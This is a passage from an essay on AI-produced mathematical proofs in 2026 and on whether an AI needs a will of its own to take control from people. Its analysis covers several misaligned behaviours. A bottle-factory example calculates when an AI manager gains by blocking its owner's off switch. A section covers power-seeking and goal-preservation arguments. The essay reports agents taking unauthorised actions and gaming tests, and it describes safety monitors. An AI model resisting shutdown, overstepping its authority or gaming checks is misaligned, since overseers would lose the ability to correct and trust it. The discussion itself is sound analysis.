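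Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the agents benefited from other people's progress. The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Millennium problem was wrong, but it led OpenAI to try a problem that was within reach. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Choosing a problem at the right moment is an important part of research, and in this case people made the choice.

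### A checked theorem and a different written proof

OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 6 October 2026) showed that the two don't match.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose someone claims that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and argues that it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The claim is true but the argument is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the supposed equivalent is −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factorisation. Lean accepted this proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

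The written and Lean proofs also differ for Navier–Stokes, though Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. At one point, the proof has to limit how much a certain function can vary. To control its first *m* derivatives, the written version uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses *m* + 5. The functions are smooth, so the extra derivative probably does no harm, but the Lean version proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the method of proving it differ. GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in about three minutes when the team asked it to examine that passage, and the team then worked through both versions in detail.

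Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully, because resolving some ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. People can still check a particular proof, as this team did, because the limit applies only to a method that always works.

The mismatch doesn't cast much doubt on the theorem. Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to learn from the result are reading a proof that no computer has checked.

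The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that, because the Lean code ran as expected, the consensus is that the theorem is true. The Clay Institute had not accepted the result in the week of the announcement, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Lei and Ren call the work a major advance.

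Other mathematicians are already using OpenAI's solution. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) use it to construct another blowup close to any given smooth flow. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies similar flows under analytic forces, which are better behaved than smooth ones.

### Hundreds of results at once

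AI's work on some less famous problems is better evidence that it can be original than its work on Navier–Stokes, because it had less help. People were already close to solving Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on it.

In about 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* dots on a flat sheet. He conjectured that the largest number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that some arrangements have more pairs than that. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post, where Bubeck said that a general model had found it without human input.

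In August, OpenAI published ten more results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says there had been no progress on the main result for each problem for at least a decade. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, and people then wrote them up with its help. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000 in total, as quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

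On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving a model about 4,000 problems, or one group for roughly every eleven problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every result came from one agent responding to one prompt. The prompt told the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was open, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

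One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at certain points, each with a coordinate called its real part. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians could already rule out zeros in a strip just below 1 that gets thinner the further it extends. OpenAI's manuscript claims to rule out all zeros with a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom thezvi quotes, said that a person who did this would get a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, "no questions asked".

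However, this result and a claimed proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, were exceptions to the usual procedure. People also edited the write-up on the zeta function to make it more readable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Checking is far from complete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at the time. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and corrected or clarified fourteen others. Such a mistake in a human paper might go unnoticed for years, so the quick withdrawal is partly a good sign. But the error also shows that the model can present a false proof as finished.

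People also selected the results. OpenAI published those it judged significant enough, and its outside advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI also withheld the full prompts and the computing time for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat claims that single agents solved problems from one prompt as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts it took, but we need to know about those attempts to judge how much the system did alone.

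### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if an infinitely thin needle can point in every direction inside it. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions. An earlier OpenAI release that month included a claimed proof for four dimensions, and the new proof covers any number of dimensions.

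The second is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose a puzzle has *n* switches and a list of conditions on how they may be set. Trying every arrangement takes up to 2^*n* attempts, a number that doubles with each extra switch. Most computer scientists assumed that even the best method would need time that grows exponentially in *n*, though perhaps more slowly than 2^*n*. OpenAI's model produced a purported proof that this is false. The company released the model's output on both problems so that experts could study it.

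OpenAI initially kept the third proof secret. Yang–Mills theory is the basis of physicists' account of subatomic particles, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a mass gap, which rules out particles without mass. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be sure it was correct before releasing it.

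Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said it was satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that the statement proved by about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but they did not claim to understand the written proof fully. Later that month they also released the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long.

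The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), denies that the result solves half of the Millennium problem. He had earlier complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement didn't make clear what "existence" meant. He is even more critical of OpenAI's claim to have rigorously constructed a version of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. That construction contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. So OpenAI may be wrong about what the mathematics means for physics, even if the computer checked it correctly.

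### Failures and disputed successes

It is hard to judge an AI system's ability from a list of its successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* argues that mathematicians need a fixed set of open problems to show how often AI succeeds. When Epoch gave models 68 open Erdős problems and a fixed budget, the best model solved only two, or about 3%. A larger budget or a newer model might do better, and some of the problems may be extremely hard. But the result is a useful contrast with OpenAI's October release, where the company chose both the problems and the successes to include.

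A case in biology shows how easily a human contribution can be overlooked. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Reuters, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times, 2026). If so, Claude may still have added something, but that would be different from finding the system unaided.

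AI also does worse when research is more open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, an agent doing this kind of research has to decide which experiments are worth running and what they show, and Lean can't check those decisions.

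### New ideas or more labour?

The mathematical results depended on different combinations of human and machine work:

| Result | What people supplied | What AI added | What is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's dots, May | The problem and the conjecture | A disproof | Praised by experts and already used in further work |
| Ten results, August | The problems, the selection and help with writing | The main arguments | Lean proofs published |
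| Navier–Stokes, September | The problem, the layering method, guidance and millions of dollars | A smooth force and a complete proof | Theorem checked in Lean; written proof differs in places |
| 722 manuscripts, October | About 4,000 problems, prompts and the selection | Most of the proofs, usually from one agent each | About 42% of main results in Lean at first; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | The problems and earlier partial results | A claimed proof and a claimed disproof | Output released for experts to study |
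| Yang–Mills existence, October | The problem, earlier techniques and a committee | A claimed proof of existence | Committee accepted the Lean proof; its significance is disputed |

People also built Lean and trained the models, partly on problems whose answers a computer can check. None of the systems chose its own field of research. But the amount of help varied widely, from a carefully managed team of 10,000 agents to a single prompt.

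Many of these results are original by the definition used here, because they are true and nobody had published them. Some also show a degree of independent judgement. Most of what a model reads about the Exponential Time Hypothesis treats it as probably true, so a correct disproof would mean the model had rejected the common view for a good reason. The same goes for Erdős's conjecture about dots. But going against expert opinion is much easier when you have a proof than when you have to act on a hunch, as the Wright brothers did.

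It is harder to say whether the systems introduced new concepts or only combined existing ones very skilfully. On Yang–Mills, the evidence favours combination. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He still considers the proof a very important milestone, but he thinks the mass gap is probably a long way off because nobody has done comparable groundwork for the AI to use. Woit also sees few of the new ideas that he thinks physics needs.

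Witten's remark suggests how a machine could surpass people without a conceptual leap. Mathematicians leave many promising ideas unfinished because following them up would take years of difficult work and the few people able to do it are busy. A company can run ten thousand AI agents on such ideas for a weekend. If many famous problems are like Yang–Mills existence, a system that excels only at completing other people's research programmes could solve more of them than the entire profession.

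The Navier–Stokes proof also looks mainly like a difficult completion of earlier work, though the people who invented the method had been unable to complete the final step. The results of May and August are harder to explain this way. If nobody had made progress on a problem for ten years or more, the missing piece was probably not obvious. Perhaps it was a known technique from another field that the specialists hadn't thought of trying. A model trained on nearly all published mathematics ought to be good at finding such techniques, and mathematicians often win prizes for doing so.

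Kontorovich's praise for the zeta result doesn't settle the matter, because he was praising the theorem's importance, and an old method might have been enough to prove it. These proofs could still contain new concepts that nobody has named, since people have hardly begun to understand them. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't distinguish important steps from routine ones.

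For some mathematicians, this understanding is the purpose of the work. After the October release, the well-known mathematician Terence Tao shared a statement from the Association for Human Mathematics. The statement described the publication of more than 700 files at once as a display of power rather than scholarship and asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports. People still have to find a proof's main idea, simplify the proof and connect it to other work before they can use it for much else.

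So far, people have done much of this digestion. Lei and Ren added a new linear model to explain the core of the vortex more clearly than OpenAI's paper did. But AI systems may also learn to explain proofs well, and their mathematical ability has improved very quickly. Even before the October release, Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, estimated that they had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher that year.

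## Would an AI need a will of its own to take control from people?

Nobody has shown that any of the systems behind these proofs wanted anything. Many people would find that reassuring, because they assume a machine would need a will of its own to take over.

### From mechanical life to computer overlords

The fear that machines could take control from people is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, suggesting that machines were a kind of mechanical life that was constantly evolving and might eventually replace people as the dominant species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society has destroyed most of its machines for this reason. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* traces this fear from Butler to the science fiction of Karel Čapek, whose robots rebel, and Isaac Asimov.

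By 2011 the fear of computers taking control was familiar enough to joke about. That February, IBM's computer Watson beat Ken Jennings on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Jennings had once won 74 games in a row. Markoff reported in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (2011) that Jennings wrote on his screen, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords", a line borrowed from *The Simpsons*.

Jennings wrote in Slate that Watson picked out the key words in a clue, searched 15 terabytes of stored text for associations, and pressed the buzzer when its confidence was high enough. An IBM engineer told him that the team had studied his old games and that "There's a lot of you in Watson." Jennings decided the match had a happy ending because people had built the winner, at least until the system "becomes sentient and figures out the nuclear launch codes", a joke in which the machine becomes dangerous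 only after it becomes sentient.

### Wiener's bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had rejected that assumption half a century earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular view that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He also disputed the conclusion people often drew from this view, that a machine must always remain under human control.

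His evidence against the popular view was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the ones it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers program could beat its programmer, who can't have given it the winning moves because he didn't know them himself.

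Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine that was faster than its makers, even if it was no cleverer. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it.

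Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

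### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

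Samuel was probably right that his program had no will, but that doesn't make machines safe. The bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel also allowed for "subsidiary intentions", and these can include ones the owner didn't foresee. If someone orders as many bottles as possible, ordinary reasoning leads from that order to buying more sand, and also to keeping the furnace running when somebody wants to turn it off. The owner may have expected only the first.

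The claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in has the same weakness Turing found in Lovelace's objection, because people can put in a rule without knowing its consequences. Samuel's case has also weakened since 1960, when he could at least say that he had specified the rules from which his program's subsidiary intentions followed. In a language model, such rules form during training, so its developers can't say the same.

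He would have had a better argument if he had pointed out that his program could only choose moves in checkers. No move in checkers can stop anyone from switching the program off, so it was harmless however well it played. The danger from a machine depends on what actions it can take as well as on what goes on inside it, and an agent that can send messages, spend money and run programs can do far more than a checkers program.

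In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were not those of "an independent will" but came from our own stupidities and shortcomings in material form. So Wiener already thought in 1952 that a machine could be dangerous without a will. Samuel preferred the calmer tone of that paper to Wiener's later concern about automation, which he called almost paranoid and largely unjustified by events, since computers had done people a great deal of good. That was a fair account of the first thirty years, when computers did narrow jobs, but Samuel himself criticised Wiener for assuming that what was difficult for computers would prove impossible.

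### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he meant roughly skill at finding ways to reach goals. The thesis is an argument against the hope that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to want the right things. For example, a chess program's makers could reward it for getting itself checkmated. Against an opponent that was also trying to lose, it would have to plan as carefully as a program trying to win.

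The thesis also conflicts with Wiener's view that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He compared intelligent machines to slaves and argued that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. But the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved. If Bostrom is right, a machine could be far more intelligent than its owner and still care only about bottles.

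The thesis is about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect any particular goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) mentions the natural objection that a system trained for some task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than wanting any of countless other things. This would rule out most of the bizarre goals in philosophers' examples, but it wouldn't help the owner of the bottle factory, whose machine already has the goal he gave it.

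### The factory under a better manager

Bostrom's second thesis is that an agent will probably do better at its final goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more capable, develops better technology and acquires resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same means.

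Suppose the bottle factory makes a million bottles a month, and the owner tells an AI manager to make as many as possible this year. The manager can foresee what Wiener's factory could not, that there is an 80% chance that the owner will stop production at the end of June. If the manager leaves the off switch alone, it can expect this many bottles, in millions:

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2

It could instead try to prevent the owner from stopping production. If this works, the factory makes 12 million bottles. If it fails, the alarmed owner shuts the factory at the end of January, after one million. If the probability of success is *s*, the expected output is 12*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 11*s*, million bottles. This is more than 7.2 million when *s* is above about 56%.

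The manager in this example compares two numbers, and the off switch affects one of them. It has no survival instinct and no dislike of its owner. A weak manager would leave the switch alone because an attempt to interfere would probably fail, while a more capable one with the same goal would interfere. So a system's good behaviour while it is weak doesn't show how it would behave once it is more capable.

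The calculation also assumes that the manager counts only bottles and gives no weight to honesty or to what the owner would want. It assumes that the manager seeks the highest possible number instead of stopping at a reasonable one, and that it has some way to interfere. People can try to change any of these conditions, and some researchers would go further and build systems with no goals at all.

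### Why most goals favour staying on

The bottle factory might be a special case, since it is easy to invent one goal that leads to trouble. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a result that holds for most goals. They represented the world as a finite set of situations with moves between them, and a goal as a score for each situation. They then asked what an agent would do if it always followed the best possible plan.

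Suppose a robot in a corridor can go left into a room where it switches off for good, or right into any of three rooms where it can stay on. The four rooms have the scores 1, 4, 7 and 10. If the robot cares about its average score over a very long time, it will go to the room that scores 10 and stay there. The scores can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, each of which gives the robot a different goal. The 10 is in the switch-off room in six of them and on the right in the other 18, so staying on is best for three quarters of the goals. With a thousand rooms on the right, only about one goal in a thousand would send the robot left.

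The main theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated worlds. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, as the three rooms contain a copy of the one. Turner and colleagues prove that, if the sets also meet a condition about how they overlap, at least as many ways of shuffling the scores among the situations favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

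power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *V*(*s*) is the highest total score the agent can expect starting from situation *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the score for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one room has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two rooms and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random scores is higher on average than a single score.

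In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the game-over screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other arrangements of the game. For most ways of scoring those arrangements, the best plan avoids dying straight away, even though most of these scoring methods have nothing to do with the game's usual points. The agent avoids the ghost because dying would cut it off from most of the arrangements worth reaching, and Turner and colleagues never assume that it wants to live.

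Turner and colleagues note that their theorem covers only perfect plans in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and real systems hardly ever have perfect plans. The theorem counts every shuffle of the scores equally, whereas developers choose a system's goals. Someone who wants the robot to switch off at the end of a shift can put the 10 in the room on the left. Turner and colleagues also say that they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others.

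### Gallow's objection

Gallow argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will do something because doing it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help most people, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much sacrifice and would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard money or redesign its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

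To test the thesis more generally, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are, because for any set of desires that favours an option such as seizing a power station, there is a mirror-image set that favours leaving it alone.

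With three or more options, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. To find how much Sia values an option, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by how much she wants it, then add up the results. If we draw her desires for the outcomes independently from the same bell curve, with spread *σ*, then her value for the whole option has this spread:

*σ* × √(Σ *p*ᵢ²)

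An option with one certain outcome has a spread of *σ*. A coin toss between two outcomes has a spread of about 0.71*σ*, because very good and very bad outcomes partly cancel. An option with a wider spread is more likely to be either the best or the worst. This bias doesn't obviously favour taking over the world, because that would leave a great deal to chance.

Gallow does find that Sia tends to keep her options open. If she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's, she will usually wait, because she would take today's only if she preferred it to every later one. This agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to an urge to survive. He imagines a game that ends if Sia makes the safe choice, but gives her the same choice again if she plays Russian roulette and survives. If her desires are random, she will usually play Russian roulette, because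 it leads to more choices.

In comments on a draft, Gallow explains that the two biases in *Instrumental Convergence?* pull in opposite directions for plans to gain power. Gaining power early leads to more choices later, so there are more such plans, but they also tend to be less predictable. He doesn't know which bias is stronger. Even if Sia is more likely to wipe out humanity than to take up gardening, both may be unlikely. Similarly, people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

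He more readily accepts one item on Bostrom's list, the tendency to preserve one's own desires. If Sia keeps her desires, she can later choose what she wants now, but if she lets someone change them, her later choices will follow the new ones. In many simple decisions this makes her more likely to keep them, which could give her a reason to resist being reprogrammed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because someone who gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal they have.

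Gallow's conclusion that these biases give only weak support to predictions of catastrophe seems right for Sia, an agent with random desires, but nobody is trying to build such an agent. Companies assign goals such as profit, growth and scientific results, and money, computing power and time help with nearly all of those. A random desire might be about anything, so these resources may not help satisfy it. The argument for instrumental convergence is therefore probably stronger for many assigned goals than for Sia's desires. It is still weak for short errands like fetching milk, but an agent with ten years to make as much money as possible has much more to gain from staying switched on.

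### The case for not worrying

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Our ancestors lived in groups where status helped them to survive and have children, so evolution gave people both traits. A machine doesn't have that history, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason to expect it to want to rule, however intelligent it became, unless somebody built in that desire.

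LeCun and Zador's argument rules out one reason a machine might seek control, which is a drive to dominate. It is a good reply to *The Simpsons* and to much science fiction, and it explains why we easily imagine ambitious machines and why we shouldn't trust our imagination. But it leaves open whether a machine without that drive, like the bottle manager, might seek control as a means to something else.

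Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, address that possibility in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change before they can make much use of a new technology. They also separate intelligence from power. A clever system can do little harm without much access, and businesses have good reasons to withhold access from a system they can't rely on. A system that took every order absurdly literally would fail at small jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of large ones.

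The bottle factory example shows a weakness in that last point, because a manager that couldn't yet get away with interfering would pass every small test. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend the methods engineers already use for unreliable parts and untrusted software, such as monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what each system may do. These measures would keep the manager's chance of success below 56% without changing its goal. The real disagreement is over whether they would work against a system much cleverer than the people who designed them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a gap in ability will develop, at least in the tasks that matter for control, while Bostrom assumes in his argument that it will.

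### What unauthorised actions reveal

In 2026, AI agents that people had given ordinary tasks took actions that nobody had authorised.

This could mean that the agents had acquired goals of their own, but they could equally have been acting on what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, which serve an assigned task. A courier who drives through red lights to deliver a parcel on time is breaking the rules for the sake of the job, while one who stops on the way to burgle a house is pursuing a goal of his own. Giving both couriers a clear road and plenty of time would tell them apart, because only the second would still break the law.

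Researchers can similarly offer an agent an authorised way to finish its task and see whether it still does what it shouldn't. They can also check whether it does the same thing during unrelated tasks, where this doesn't help. Behaviour that disappears when it no longer helps with the task probably served the assigned goal. The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence but isn't conclusive, since a model's stated steps don't always match what produced its answer.

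Training makes it harder to distinguish an agent's own goals from those it was assigned. Suppose developers want an agent to write good programs, and they reward it whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to pass the tests by any means available, like a student who cares about the grade and not the subject. Nobody assigned that goal, so by the definition used here it is the agent's own, although it is very modest and has nothing to do with freedom or ambition.

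An unauthorised action alone is therefore weak evidence that a machine has goals of its own. It is stronger evidence against the idea that a machine without such goals will stay within its instructions. It also counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, because their approach depends on effective limits. But they could answer that engineers improve safeguards by learning from failures, as long as those failures are small.

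### Losing control by giving it away

Both Bostrom and his critics imagine an AI that acts against people's wishes. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people lose their independence without this conflict, because a machine looks after them so completely that they can no longer live without it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a modern version of this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

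"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even when nobody asks for their opinion, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, the institutions can run without them. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial analogy, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

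Each step can be sensible. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on 1,000 loans, and the system gets 10 wrong. An employee who reviews every decision corrects half of the mistakes but also wrongly reverses 2% of the 990 good decisions, which is about 20. The bank then makes about 25 mistakes instead of 10. It will do better if it stops the reviews, and a competitor that has already stopped them will have lower costs. After a few years, nobody at the bank may know how to judge a loan. If the system then starts making a new kind of mistake, the bank may have no one who can recognise it.

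Kulveit and colleagues worry that this could happen in many institutions at once and that the changes would reinforce one another. People who lost their economic importance would have less political influence, making it harder for them to pass laws to protect what remained. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

The argument is difficult to test because it concerns whole societies over many years. It may be weakest in assuming that people will keep handing over decisions after they notice what they are losing. Voters can require human judges and officials even where machines would be cheaper, and owners can pay to maintain skills, as airlines do when they make pilots practise flying by hand. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there will be time to do this. But competition puts any one company or country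 that holds back at a disadvantage, and people are less likely to resist losing control when it happens through a series of improvements.

### What each danger requires

The dangers differ in how much the machine has to think for itself:

| Danger | What the machine needs |
|---|---|
| A fast machine carries out a badly chosen order, as in Wiener's factory | None of the four senses |
| An agent resists people in order to complete an assigned task | Self-direction, and probably some originality to get round new obstacles |
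| A system seeks control for ends that nobody assigned | Own goals and self-direction, and probably originality |
| People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | None of the four senses |

Only one of these dangers requires an AI to have goals of its own, which is the closest of the four senses to what Samuel meant by a will. Proof that machines would never have such goals would rule out the overlords of science fiction, but not the dangers of the bottle factory and the bank.

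None of them requires independent judgement, which could make some of them less likely. A manager that checked its order against everything else it knew about the owner would realise that he didn't want unsold bottles, and would ask him before making more. But people could also become more willing to hand over decisions to a system that often caught their mistakes, because they would trust it more. And a manager that was usually right when it disagreed with the owner might learn to carry on without asking him.

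## Could an AI surpass people and still only answer questions?

The AI managing the bottle factory would find it much harder to interfere with the off switch if it could only give advice. The owner would ask how many bottles to make, read the answer and decide for himself. Several researchers have hoped to limit superhuman systems to this role. People would get better answers than any person could give, but would still choose the questions and take any action themselves.

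### A map that doesn't drive

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed building AI as a tool instead of an agent. He was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was criticising an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which planned routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another or ignore the program.

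In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

A chatbot that only replies in text is a tool in this sense. But the same model becomes an agent once developers let it run programs or send messages, so whether a model is a tool or an agent depends mostly on what people connect it to.

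The arrangement also keeps people in charge only while they can judge the AI's advice. Most drivers would notice if a suggested route went into the sea, but a finance minister given a 400-page economic plan by a system that has been right for years may be unable to spot a disastrous step in it, and will probably approve the plan.

*Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, one of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better than anyone at carrying out plans. If a company asks how to raise its profits, the AI might therefore recommend that the company let it set prices. The AI doesn't have to want power to recommend this, because the advice may be correct.

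### Many limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He began instead with the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform for people. In a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) pointed out that research and development itself consists of tasks. People can automate those tasks one by one, which would produce a growing collection of services that could perform any task, including developing new services.

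Such a collection would be general in the way a city is. People in a city can get surgery, bread and opera although no one person there can provide all three, and when they want something new, somebody starts a business to offer it.

If a town wanted a new hospital, one AI service might propose designs while others looked for structural faults, estimated costs and predicted what patients would dislike. The council would pick a design, and other services would draw up the detailed plans. Each service would have a limited job, a budget and a deadline. The town could order an agent too, but the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI services* quotes Drexler describing agents as "a class of service-providing products" and not what drives progress. He still assumes that worries about agents are important, according to a disclaimer quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

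AI companies have since built something like Drexler's automated research and development, but mostly out of agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitoring system screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked more than 20,000 actions.

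Having a separate service check the work fits Drexler's approach well. But if the two services run on the same model, they may miss the same mistakes.

### Estimating what is true

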